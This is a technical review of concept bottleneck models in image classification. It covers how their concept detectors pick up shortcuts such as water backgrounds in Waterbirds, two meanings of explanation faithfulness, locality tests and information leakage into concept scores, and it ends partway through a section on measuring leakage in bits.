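# Robustness to spurious correlations and the faithfulness of concept-based explanations

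## Concept bottleneck models, shortcuts and the two meanings of faithfulness

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that classifies an input in two steps. It first scores human-named concepts, such as "webbed feet" or "long tail", and then predicts a label from those scores alone. The scores can therefore also serve as an explanation. Someone who wonders why a photograph was labelled "waterbird" can look up which concepts scored high and how much each one counted. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its name and usual form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, though they trace the basic idea to older systems for recognising faces and animals.

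Image classifiers, including CBMs, also tend to learn shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature, such as the water behind a duck, that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change. Engineers have ways to make a model stop using a shortcut, but an explanation that was true before the repair may not be true afterward. Whether it is depends on how the CBM works internally and on what "true" means.

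### From a photograph to a label

The concept detector $g$ turns an image $x$ into $k$ scores, one per concept, and the label head $f$ turns those scores into a prediction, $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. This notation is not standard, and Sinha and Zhang (2025) swap the two letters in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*. In the bird classifier of Koh and colleagues, the detector is Inception-v3, a large image network, and the head is a single linear layer.

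Suppose a hypothetical model with three concepts classifies a photograph of a gull on a lake. Its detector outputs 0.90 for "webbed feet", 0.20 for "long tail" and 0.80 for "lake". The head multiplies these by its weights, 2.0, −1.0 and 1.5, to get contributions of 1.8, −0.2 and 1.2. It adds them to a constant of −1.0, and the logistic function turns the total of 1.8 into a probability of 0.86 for "waterbird". The explanation is the list of contributions, which shows that the feet raised the score most, the lake raised it less, and the tail lowered it slightly.

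Everything after the concept scores can be inspected, but the detector that produces them is an ordinary deep network. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes this black-box concept prediction as a limitation of CBMs in general, and says the field has no systematic way to check whether a detector learned a concept as intended or through a spurious correlation.

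The 0.90 above is a soft score, a continuous value passed to the head without rounding. Some CBMs round it first, so the head receives only hard scores of 0 or 1. Others pass on the logit, the number that the logistic function converts into a probability; a score of 0.83 corresponds to a logit of 1.59. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) formally defines a CBM with scores between 0 and 1 and treats the logit versions as variants. The choice matters in practice because differences that look negligible as probabilities can be large as logits. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to logits of 4.6 and 6.9.

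### Independent, sequential and joint training

Training requires images with both a label $y$ and a value $c_j$ for each concept. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them. In independent training the detector learns to predict the concepts from images while the head learns to predict labels from the true concept values, and the two parts meet only at test time. Sequential training produces the detector in the same way, then freezes it and fits the head to the detector's own scores, mistakes included. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising a single loss:

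$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

$L_Y$ measures the error in the label and $L_{C_j}$ the error in the $j$-th concept. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concept errors count relative to the label error. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose "concepts" can be anything that helps predict the label. The model approaches the sequentially trained one as $\lambda$ grows without limit. Label errors change the concept detector only in joint training, so this is the only case where the label loss can directly push a score away from the concept it is named after.

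On a bird task with 200 species, Koh and colleagues measured these test errors:

| Training | What the head learns from | Label error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept values | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | Scores of a frozen detector | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | Scores of a detector that learns alongside it | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network, no concept training | – | 17.5% | – |

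*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) states that joint training gives the best labels, independent training gives the best concepts, and sequential training has the drawbacks of both. The results of the 2020 experiments are less clear-cut. Independent and sequential training train the concept detector in the same way, so any gap in concept accuracy between them is noise, and on birds the joint model had the lowest concept error of the three. On knee x-rays, the other task, the sequential model tied with the joint model on label error and beat the independent one.

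### Interventions

Because the head depends on the image only through the scores, a person can intervene by overwriting a score and seeing how the prediction changes. In the gull example, changing the "lake" score from 0.80 to 0 removes 1.2 from the total and lowers the probability of "waterbird" from 0.86 to 0.65. Koh and colleagues stress that such an edit changes a number inside the model, not the world. It shows how the head responds to the "lake" score, but not what in the photograph made the detector produce that score.

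*Concept Bottleneck Models* used interventions mainly to correct mistakes. On the knee x-rays, replacing two predicted concepts with a radiologist's values cut the error in the severity grade, which runs from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in one joint model, with $\lambda$ at 0.01, low enough on that task for the label loss to dominate, putting in the true values made the predictions slightly worse. Its head had learned to predict the label from scores that no longer lined up with the concepts.

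Interventions are harder when the concept scores are logits. A true value of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so for the bird models Koh and colleagues set the score to the 95th percentile of that concept's training logits if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) object that there is no well-defined way to convert a concept value back to a score, because the score may also hold other information about the image, which changes when the score is overwritten. Giving the head probabilities instead of logits at least avoids the infinite values. When Koh and colleagues did this in a joint bird model, interventions worked better, but label error without any intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

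### Birds, backgrounds and worst-group accuracy

The bird photographs come from the dataset usually called CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It has 11,788 images of 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups. Belly colour, for instance, is one group with 15 options. Most attributes concern the colour, pattern or shape of a body part.

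Crowdworkers without birding expertise supplied the attribute labels, and they often disagreed, for example about whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the winning value. They kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species, and later work, including some from 2026, reuses this list. Because the resulting labels depend only on species, a detector that recognised the species by any means, including the background, could get every concept right. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that CUB images overlap with ImageNet, on which networks such as Inception-v3 are usually pretrained, so test accuracies may be somewhat inflated.

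Waterbirds is a dataset made from CUB to study shortcuts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is either "waterbird" or "landbird". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the background predicts the label very well. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both, so the background doesn't help predict the label. The bird's anatomy is the core feature, meaning that its relation to the label holds when conditions change.

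Label and background together define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\min_{(a,\,y)} \Pr(\hat{y} = y \mid a, y)$$

where $a$ is the background. A ResNet-50, a common image network, reached 97.3% average test accuracy after ordinary training and 60.0% on its worst group, even though it had classified every training image correctly. The average looks so good partly because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the skewed training set, where the awkward groups hardly count. By minimising the loss on the worst group and stopping training early, they raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%. These networks have no concept layer, so the result concerns robustness and has no bearing on explanations.

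Researchers still use Waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on both the original dataset and a version with corrected labels, and finds that most competing methods lose worst-group accuracy when the mix of species inside the rare group shifts. High worst-group accuracy therefore shows good performance only on the groups that researchers defined.

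### Two meanings of "faithful"

Suppose two CBMs both label the gull "waterbird". In the first, the "lake" score is high because the picture contains a lake, and the head gives that score a large weight. "Waterbird, because lake" is therefore a correct account of the model, even though a lake is a poor reason to call a bird a waterbird. The second CBM puts the weight on "webbed feet", but its "webbed feet" score rises whenever there is water in the picture and barely responds to feet. Its explanation, "waterbird, because webbed feet", sounds right but is a false account of how the model reached the label.

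The two models could give the same label to every image in Waterbirds. Their worst-group accuracy would then be identical, and no measure based only on their labels could distinguish them.

Faithfulness can mean two things. Concept faithfulness is the degree to which a score tracks the concept it is named after. Computational faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the information that produced the prediction. The lake model has both and is still a bad model of birds. The webbed-feet model has neither. Readers will take its explanation to be about feet, but the information that moved the prediction was about water. The explanation is accurate only in the narrow sense that the head multiplied a number called "webbed feet" by a large weight.

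*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) similarly distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In the bird example, anyone can object to "lake" in a list of reasons, but nobody would suspect "webbed feet", even if the explanation is unfaithful. *AnyBottle* (2026), which trains a CBM to imitate an existing black-box network, warns that even a faithful bottleneck may reproduce that network's shortcut, and that a compact, coherent set of concepts does not prove the network is free of one.

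Authors use the word "faithful" in both senses, often without saying which. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) mean that an explanation represents the model's internal computation. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) are close to this sense in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* when they write that leakage undermines faithfulness. Leakage is information in a concept score beyond what the true concept value carries. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) ask whether a model detects its concepts faithfully. Moreau and colleagues combine the two senses, starting from the model's "true reasoning process" and then requiring both accurate detection and the absence of leakage.

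Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit definition of faithfulness on the concept side in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They study CBMs that add a concept layer to a fixed, already trained network, and they call the layer faithful if it minimises the expected error between its scores and the true concepts on images from the actual task. They note that this differs from the sense used in the leakage literature. A detector that is optimal in their sense outputs the expected concept value given the whole image. If tall grass hides a bird's feet, water in the background is legitimate evidence about the feet, so a score can meet this definition and still depend on the background.

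High concept accuracy does not establish either property. If all waterbirds had webbed feet and no landbirds did, a detector that responds only to water would be right about "webbed feet" on 95% of the Waterbirds training images but only 50% of the balanced test images. Koh and colleagues caution in a footnote that models that learn spurious correlations can have high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear classifiers trained to find concepts inside a network are often highly accurate while relying heavily on features that are only correlated with the concept.

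Even when a concept detector is right on every image, its accuracy doesn't show how the model computes the label. Suppose the detector gives "webbed feet" a score of 0.95 for ducks on a lake, 0.60 for ducks in a forest and 0.10 for landbirds anywhere. With a cut-off at 0.5, its concept accuracy is 100%. A head with a weight of 10 and a constant of −8 then gives the duck on the lake a total of 1.5 and labels it a waterbird, but gives the duck in the forest −2 and labels it a landbird. The detector correctly found webbed feet on both ducks, so the labels differ only because the background changed the score. Almudévar and colleagues point out that the concept loss trains each score to contain its concept but does nothing to keep other information out, so in the worst case a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

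An engineer can make a concept bottleneck model ignore the lake, perhaps by deleting the "lake" concept or retraining the detector, and raise worst-group accuracy, but the explanation may no longer describe what the model computes. Checking this requires measuring both the labels the model gives waterbirds away from water and the information inside its concept scores. Most studies measure only one of these, rather than both on the same model.

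## How concept detectors come to rely on shortcuts

Koh and colleagues hoped that a concept layer would make models less dependent on shortcuts. A bird's wings and bill identify its species on any background, so a model that predicts the species only from concepts such as "black wing" might keep working when the background changes. To test this, they built TravelingBirds, which, like Waterbirds, consists of CUB birds pasted onto new backgrounds, taken from Places, a dataset of images grouped by type of location. For the training set, they randomly assigned each of the 200 species its own type of scene, so all robins might appear against the sky. They reshuffled the scenes for the test set, where all robins might appear on grassy plains.

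The standard network without concepts got 62.7% of the test labels wrong, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent CBMs and 49.6% for the sequential CBM. The standard network had been more accurate than all three on ordinary CUB photographs, so the concept layer made the labels more robust. They were still far from robust, since the joint model's label error was more than double its 19.9% on ordinary photographs. Concept error also roughly doubled, from just over 3% to about 7%. An error of 7% is worse than it sounds because, according to Koh and colleagues, the average CUB concept is absent about nine times as often as it is present, so a detector that always answered "absent" would have a concept error of only 10%.

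Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to species sharing concepts. Each concept occurs in at least ten species, so "black wing" appears in at least ten types of scene in training, while each species appears in just one. This makes the link between background and concept weaker than the link between background and species, but doesn't remove it. Each type of scene belonged to a single species, and the concept labels depend only on species, so the scene still determined every concept label in the training set. A detector could learn which scenes go with black wings, and the doubled concept error suggests that the detectors learned some of these associations.

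Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment. They say the benefit depends on the choice of concepts and on how conditions change, and they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help. On Waterbirds, for instance, if "webbed feet" appeared with water backgrounds as often as the label "waterbird" does, a model could gain nothing by predicting webbed feet first.

### Correct labels, wrong features

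A concept label indicates whether a concept is present in an image, but not where it is. Training adjusts the detector to reduce the difference between its score and the label, so the detector can learn to rely on any pattern in the image that reduces this difference.

Suppose a training set has 100 waterbirds, all with webbed feet, and 100 landbirds, all without. Water is in the background for 95 of the waterbirds and 5 of the landbirds, and 30 of the waterbirds are swimming with their feet out of sight. A webbed-feet detector that responds only to visible webbed feet gets 170 of the 200 images right. One that responds only to water gets 190 right. One that responds to either gets 195 right, because it identifies every waterbird and is wrong only on the five landbirds near water. The labels are all correct, since the swimming birds do have webbed feet, but the detector that uses only the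 feet is the least accurate of the three.

The usual species-wide CUB labels make the problem worse, because they stay the same whether or not the body part is in view. CUB records which parts are visible in each photograph, but Koh and colleagues used that information only for interventions, not for training. A detector therefore has to output "webbed feet" for photographs that show no feet, which it can only do by using something else in the picture.

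That something else need not be the background. It can also be another part of the bird, because many concepts occur together. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, prove a result about how far a detector could get on such correlations alone. Suppose it already predicts some concepts perfectly, and $s$ facts about those concepts serve as clues to another concept, $j$. Each clue is true of at least a fraction $\beta$ of the images, and whenever it is true, it gives the right value of concept $j$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Then there is a predictor for concept $j$ that uses nothing but the other concepts and has an error of at most

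$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

The first term covers images where a clue is wrong, and the second covers images where no clue is present. With ten clues, each true of 30% of images and right 97% of the time, the bound is $0.03 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.058$. The detector could then be about 94% accurate on "tail colour" without using the tail at all. The second term has this form only if the clues occur independently, since ten clues that always appear together cover no more images than one. The theorem also shows only that such a predictor exists, so experiments are needed to find out whether training produces one.

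### Saliency maps

The experiments below concern concept faithfulness and do not measure worst-group accuracy. The earliest used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel of an image influences a score. One common method, Integrated Gradients, changes a baseline image, such as random noise, into the original image in small steps and adds up how strongly the score responds to each pixel along the way.

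Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made saliency maps for CBMs trained on CUB. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg with all three saliency methods they tried. They chose training images on which the models had predicted these concepts correctly, so prediction errors don't explain the maps. They found the same thing in joint and independent models. The detector in an independent CBM is trained without the label loss, so training to predict the species cannot fully explain the result.

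*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also reports that CUB concepts with similar scores often have similar maps. Looking at a single map can therefore be misleading. A map for "short bill" that highlights the head looks correct, but the maps for several unrelated concepts may highlight the same pixels.

These findings are suggestive at best, because a saliency map is an uncertain explanation of a network. When a map covers the whole bird, the detector may be using the whole bird, or it may be using only the wing while the saliency method spreads the wing's influence too widely. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to CBMs. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues instead that the negative results come from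 particular kinds of dataset. Without tests on other kinds, such as data with separate concept labels for each image, it argues, people may wrongly assume that CBMs cannot use the right features.

### Removing parts and separating pairs

A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the score changes. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) edited the bill out of a CUB photograph, and the detector still gave high scores to three concepts about the bill. Two of those scores stayed high even when the researchers removed the whole head. This illustrates the problem, but it rests on a few hand-edited pictures, and a headless bird is unlike anything in the training data.

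They also devised a test that needs no image editing. For each pair of concepts, they separated test images with both concepts or neither from those with only one. In CUB, the most strongly correlated pairs include a blue forehead with a blue crown and yellow underparts with a yellow belly. A detector that had learned each concept separately should do about equally well on both sets of images. For highly correlated pairs, accuracy was lower on images with only one of the two concepts. The photographs are real, so odd-looking edits cannot explain this result. However, the more tightly two concepts are correlated, the fewer images show one without the other. On a dataset of German traffic signs, only 18 of 903 pairs had enough images for the comparison.

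To control the correlations, Heidemann and colleagues rendered scenes that each contained two to four of six possible solid shapes. In one training set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) always appeared together. On test images where the two shapes varied independently, the detector was 99.5% accurate for the torus but only 43.1% accurate for the icosphere. The icosphere result is worse than random guessing would achieve on balanced data, and it is consistent with a detector that reports an icosphere whenever it detects a torus.

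With a perfect correlation, the labels don't show which of the two shapes is the icosphere, so some failure of this kind is unavoidable. When Heidemann and colleagues used all the training data, accuracy on the icosphere fell only once the correlation reached about 0.9, but with less data it fell at lower correlations. They trained one model on half the data with a correlation of 0.89, and the usual test accuracy revealed no problem because the test images had the same correlation as the training images. Removing the shapes or checking images with only one of the two did reveal the problem.

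A correlation between two concepts can also reduce accuracy on a third. When cubes always appeared with tori, accuracy on cylinders fell to 77.2%. Heidemann and colleagues suspected that cubes and cylinders share visual features, which the network fails to learn if it can detect cubes through tori. When they trained a separate network for each concept, accuracy on cylinders rose by 21 percentage points, which supports this explanation.

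Rendered shapes are much simpler than photographs. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which introduces other synthetic benchmarks for CBMs, reasonably suggests that findings from such data should transfer to real tasks that share the mechanism, though the exact accuracies may not. The mechanism here is probably widespread. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes a similar problem in ordinary image networks, whose internal representations of two concepts become entangled when the concepts tend to occur together.

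### Measuring which part of the image matters

Raman and colleagues define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines whether the concept is present. For "tail colour", this would be the tail. A detector respects locality if its score depends only on the pixels in that region. They measure locality in three ways.

The first measure, locality leakage, is the largest change in a score that an adversary can cause without touching the concept's local region:

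$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'}\ \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|$$

Here $x'$ can be any image that matches $x$ inside the local region of concept $j$. Locality leakage concerns which pixels affect a concept score, so it is different from the leakage of label information into concept scores.

Raman and colleagues tested this on simple images with a triangle or a square at each of up to eight positions. The shapes varied independently, so there were no correlations between positions to learn as shortcuts. All their models reached perfect accuracy on concepts and labels, but locality leakage was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 in every model, and above 0.9 in the models with seven layers. Early stopping, weight penalties and training on adversarial images did not solve the problem without lowering accuracy.

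An adversary's image may look unlike anything in the detector's training data, so Raman and colleagues also searched for images close to the original. Some of these still produced locality leakage near 1. But their second test suggests that even when changing pixels outside a concept's region can manipulate its score, the score may not normally depend on those pixels. They covered part of the image with a black mask and compared the change in a concept's score when the mask hid that concept's region with the change when it hid another concept's region. If a detector respects locality, the score should change only in the first case. A seven-layer model with a locality leakage of 1.000 on the synthetic shapes behaved almost exactly this way, with scores changing by 0.500 on average when the mask covered the right shape and by 0.052 when it covered a different one.

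The same test gave a much worse result on the bird dataset CUB, where scores changed by 0.113 when the mask covered the relevant body part and by 0.107 when it covered an unrelated one. The detector could still predict the colour of a masked tail, which Raman and colleagues attribute to its use of the head and body. They add that the tail is hidden in some CUB photographs, so a detector has to infer its colour from elsewhere. The gap was wider on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes where the concepts are objects such as bowls, with changes of 0.144 for relevant masks and 0.095 for unrelated ones. Black patches are unlike the training images, but that applies to both masks equally, so it does not explain why the relevant mask mattered so little more on CUB. Masks filled with average pixel values gave the same pattern.

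Raman and colleagues recommend some newer designs partly because they had lower locality leakage. One is the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Its masking results are less encouraging. On the synthetic shapes, its scores changed by 0.380 when the relevant region was masked and 0.355 when an irrelevant one was, a far smaller gap than in the ordinary CBM. On CUB, the scores barely changed under either mask (0.035 and 0.034), so the model's stability there does not come from having learned to find parts such as the tail.

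The third measure, locality intervention, uses only real images. For each image, Raman and colleagues look for another with the same true value of the concept and as different a score as possible. This avoids unnatural inputs, but it compares two whole images, so the scores may differ because a wing is blurred in one of them rather than because the background changed. The measure improved when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it had already fallen to 0.06 on the synthetic shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO. Raman and colleagues left out combinations by removing the images that contained them, so some of the improvement may be due to more training data.

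One remedy is to collect images with more varied combinations of concepts, such as ducks on land and blue birds with yellow heads. Raman's theorem and Heidemann's results with shapes both support this, since a detector cannot use one concept as a stand-in for another if the two often occur apart. But this variety is hard to get from photographs alone. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that even LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images, has few or no examples of many plausible combinations, such as a melted apple.

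### Swapping one attribute at a time

Image generators can now produce combinations of species and attributes that are missing from the training data. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) used one to make 38,400 synthetic images of CUB bird species, each with a single attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. CUB's training images include blue jays and yellow crowns, but never together. If a detector trained on them responds to the crown itself, it should report a yellow crown and stop reporting a blue one.

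Prompting the generator for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to produce an ordinary blue jay. The generator works by removing noise from an image step by step, so Bader and colleagues ran it on two images at once from the same starting noise, with one prompt for a blue jay with a yellow crown and another for any bird with a yellow crown. They averaged the two noise predictions where these were similar, relaxed this averaging as the images took shape, and then discarded the second image. They generated 500 images for each pairing of a species with an attribute and used a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) to pick the best 50. Human annotators then checked samples and removed attributes and pairings that were poorly rendered. The final set covers 33 species and 32 new attributes.

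The published CBMs use only 17 of those attributes. On these, Bader and colleagues measured how often each model detected the new attribute and how often it stopped reporting the old one:

| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| Joint CBM | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| Independent CBM, separate labels for each image | 32.8% | 73.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% |
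| Human volunteers | 94.0% | 96.8% |

On real CUB photographs, the first two models were about 96% accurate for the same attributes. In one example from Bader and colleagues, a CBM gave an altered blue jay exactly the concepts of an ordinary one. They conclude that the models infer concepts from the species instead of detecting them in the image. If so, a reader of the explanation would think that the model recognised a blue jay by its blue crown, when it actually reported a blue crown because the bird looked like a blue jay.

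Bader and colleagues stress that every CBM detected the new attribute less often than the 50% expected from chance, but 50% is a poor baseline for concepts that are usually absent. Some models tend to answer "absent". For example, the CBMs trained on soft labels, which reflect how confident the annotators were, found the new attribute in at most 13% of pictures and dropped the old one in more than 90%. The ordinary CBMs kept reporting the old attribute in nearly half of the cases after it was gone, which a bias toward "absent" cannot explain. For these models, the table's second column, on the old attribute, is better evidence than the first that the score follows something other than the attribute.

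The third row partly answers the objection that negative results come from giving all birds of a species the same labels. With separate labels for each image, the model more often stopped predicting the old attribute but less often detected the new one, so it may again have shifted toward predicting "absent". CUB's image-level labels are also noisy, so this isn't a clean test. Bader and colleagues found that only 57.5% of the image-level labels for the attributes in question agreed with the majority label for the species.

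Bader and colleagues also do not report how the CBMs score on synthetic birds with no attribute changed. Without those scores, we cannot tell how much of the drop from 96% on SUB is due to the swapped attribute, since some of it may come from the switch from photographs to generated pictures. Human volunteers could easily see the new attributes, but the pictures vary in how well they preserve the original bird. For 6 of the 33 species, human checkers recognised the original bird no more than half the time.

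## How concept scores carry information that their names do not mention

Leakage, the extra information in a concept score, can appear as small score differences between images that show the concept equally clearly. If such a difference helps predict the label, the head can use it, and the explanation will wrongly attribute its effect to the concept. The studies in this section examine how leakage affects computational faithfulness, and none of them measured worst-group accuracy.

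Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of ducks, geese, robins and jays, and a CBM has a single concept, "webbed feet". Its detector gives every duck 0.91, every goose 0.83 and every other bird 0.10. With a cut-off at 0.5, it correctly identifies which birds have webbed feet. As logits, the scores for ducks and geese are 2.31 and 1.59. A head that multiplies the logit by 10 and subtracts 19.5 gets about 3.6 for a duck and −3.6 for a goose, so it predicts "duck" with probability 0.97 for a duck and 0.03 for a goose. The explanation for both predictions is "webbed feet", which ducks and geese share.

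### Where the extra information comes from

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, explain why concept scores carry information beyond the named concept even when training does not reward it. A soft score depends on how far an image lies from the detector's boundary between "present" and "absent". Similar images tend to lie at similar distances, so the score also reflects the kind of image.

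A concept detector's soft scores can carry information that the concepts' names do not mention. In one experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones in a subset with no fours or fives. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, and a head that used their true values could only guess, with 50% accuracy. A head that used the detector's soft scores reached 69%. The two scores roughly followed the main direction in which the images vary, and this direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The detector was trained before the head, without access to the odd-or-even labels.

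The amount of usable extra information depends on the form of the scores. In a synthetic task with three concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues predicted 74.5% of labels correctly from the true concept values and 95.9% from a detector's raw outputs. Mapping the outputs to the range from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy to 89.5%, because it distorted the data and made the labels harder to separate. A concept bottleneck model's label accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its concepts matter for the task.

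Joint training further encourages leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a detector that scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs. Both animals have both features, so these small differences barely raise the concept loss, but they let the head distinguish cats from dogs, which sharply lowers the label loss.

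In the duck and goose example, a small increase in concept loss can allow a much larger drop in label loss. If the dataset contains only these two birds and all of them score 0.91, the average concept loss is 0.09, and the label loss is 0.69 because the head has no information to separate them. Lowering the geese to 0.83 raises the concept loss by 0.05 and cuts the label loss to 0.03. The weight $\lambda$ on the concept loss would have to exceed 14 for this change to increase the total loss. Even then, the detector could use a smaller gap between the scores and the head could magnify it with a larger weight, so a high $\lambda$ discourages leakage without ruling it out.

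Sequential training does not train the detector to encode extra information about the task in its scores, but the head can still use whatever information the frozen detector's scores contain. An independently trained head never learns to use the difference between scores such as 0.83 and 0.91, though its output still varies with the scores if they are soft at test time.

An incomplete concept list makes leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues built a dataset from three independent yes-or-no facts, with a positive label whenever at least two were true, and gave a joint CBM only two of the facts as concepts. Those two determine the label only when they agree; otherwise it depends on the third. A head that used the true values of the two facts got 75% of labels right. Its AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.875, while the CBM's was 0.999.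 Each of the CBM's two concept scores also predicted the missing fact with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a score without leakage.

Adding the third concept did not eliminate the problem, since each score still predicted the other concepts with an AUC above 0.6. An extra score with no assigned concept did not reliably capture the missing fact, and it sometimes captured information about the two named concepts instead. Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concept whitening, which forces the scores to be uncorrelated, and found that they could still predict each concept from the parts of the representation assigned to the others. One reason is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a number drawn symmetrically around zero is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines that square exactly.

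### Hard scores and side channels

Rounding 0.83 and 0.91 to 1 gives the head the same input for ducks and geese. The head in Havasi and colleagues' hard CBM learns from true concept values and accepts only 0 or 1. To label an image, the model averages the head's predictions over concept values sampled using the detector's probabilities. A score of 0.83 weights the prediction for "present" by 83% and the prediction for "absent" by 17%. Raising the score to 0.91 can change the probability of a label by at most 0.08, so the head cannot magnify the gap between the scores as it did in the duck example.

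Hard scores can still carry extra information through their errors. If a "webbed feet" detector responds to water, a score of 1 for a bird without webbed feet indicates water in the background. A long list of hard scores can also describe an image in more detail than the concept names suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by dividing the space of MNIST images at random and recording the side on which each image fell. As they added more of these concepts, hard values predicted the digit's parity more accurately, though soft scores always did better. The hard values appear to be the concepts' own labels rather than a detector's output. In that case they leaked nothing in the strict sense, but the result shows that a head can predict labels well from meaningless concepts.

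Hard CBMs often have lower label accuracy than soft ones. Havasi and colleagues attribute this partly to incomplete concept lists and propose a side channel, a small set of unnamed yes-or-no values that the model learns alongside the named concepts. During training, the label loss uses the true values of the named concepts, so it does not train their scores to carry other information. This may be why the side channel can work where the unassigned score of Mahinpei and colleagues failed.

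The explanation is then openly partial, because some of the prediction comes from values without names. When an application needs a full explanation, a small network can estimate the side-channel values from the named concepts alone, so the side channel adds nothing further from the image. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the extra information also gives an estimate of how complete the concept list is:

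$$C = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

This is the share of the available label information that the named concepts supply. A value of 1 means that the image adds no information about the label beyond those concepts.

Havasi and colleagues attribute the rest of the accuracy gap to detectors that predict each concept separately and so cannot represent constraints such as an animal having either fur or scales. Their detector predicts concepts in sequence, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones. They report that the two changes make hard CBMs competitive with leaky soft ones on label accuracy, with much better concept accuracy and more successful interventions. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, keep soft scores. They use Monte-Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random units switched off, and report that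 the resulting scores contain no leaked information.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Two quantities from information theory, entropy and mutual information, can measure leakage. Entropy, written $H(y)$, is how uncertain someone is about $y$ before learning anything else. Four equally common species have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any one of them. Mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, is how much learning $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$. If two of the four species have webbed feet, learning whether a bird has them leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the concept carries 1 bit of information about the species.

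Moreau and colleagues use two scores that they credit to Parisini and colleagues (2025). Concepts-task leakage compares what the predicted score $\hat{c}_i$ and the true concept $c_i$ reveal about the label:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{I(y;\hat{c}_i) - I(y;c_i),\ 0\}}{H(y)}$$

In the four-species example, a score of 0.91 identifies a duck and 0.83 identifies a goose, but robins and jays both score 0.10 and can't be told apart. The average remaining uncertainty is half a bit, so the score carries 1.5 bits about the species. The true concept carries 1 bit, so the leakage is (1.5 − 1)/2, or 0.25. Rounding the scores reduces the leakage to 0.

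Inter-concept leakage measures whether two scores share more information than their concepts do. In the version that Moreau and colleagues use, it is

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \frac{\max\{I(\hat{c}_i;\hat{c}_j) - I(c_i;c_j),\ 0\}}{\sqrt{H(\hat{c}_i)\,H(\hat{c}_j)}}$$

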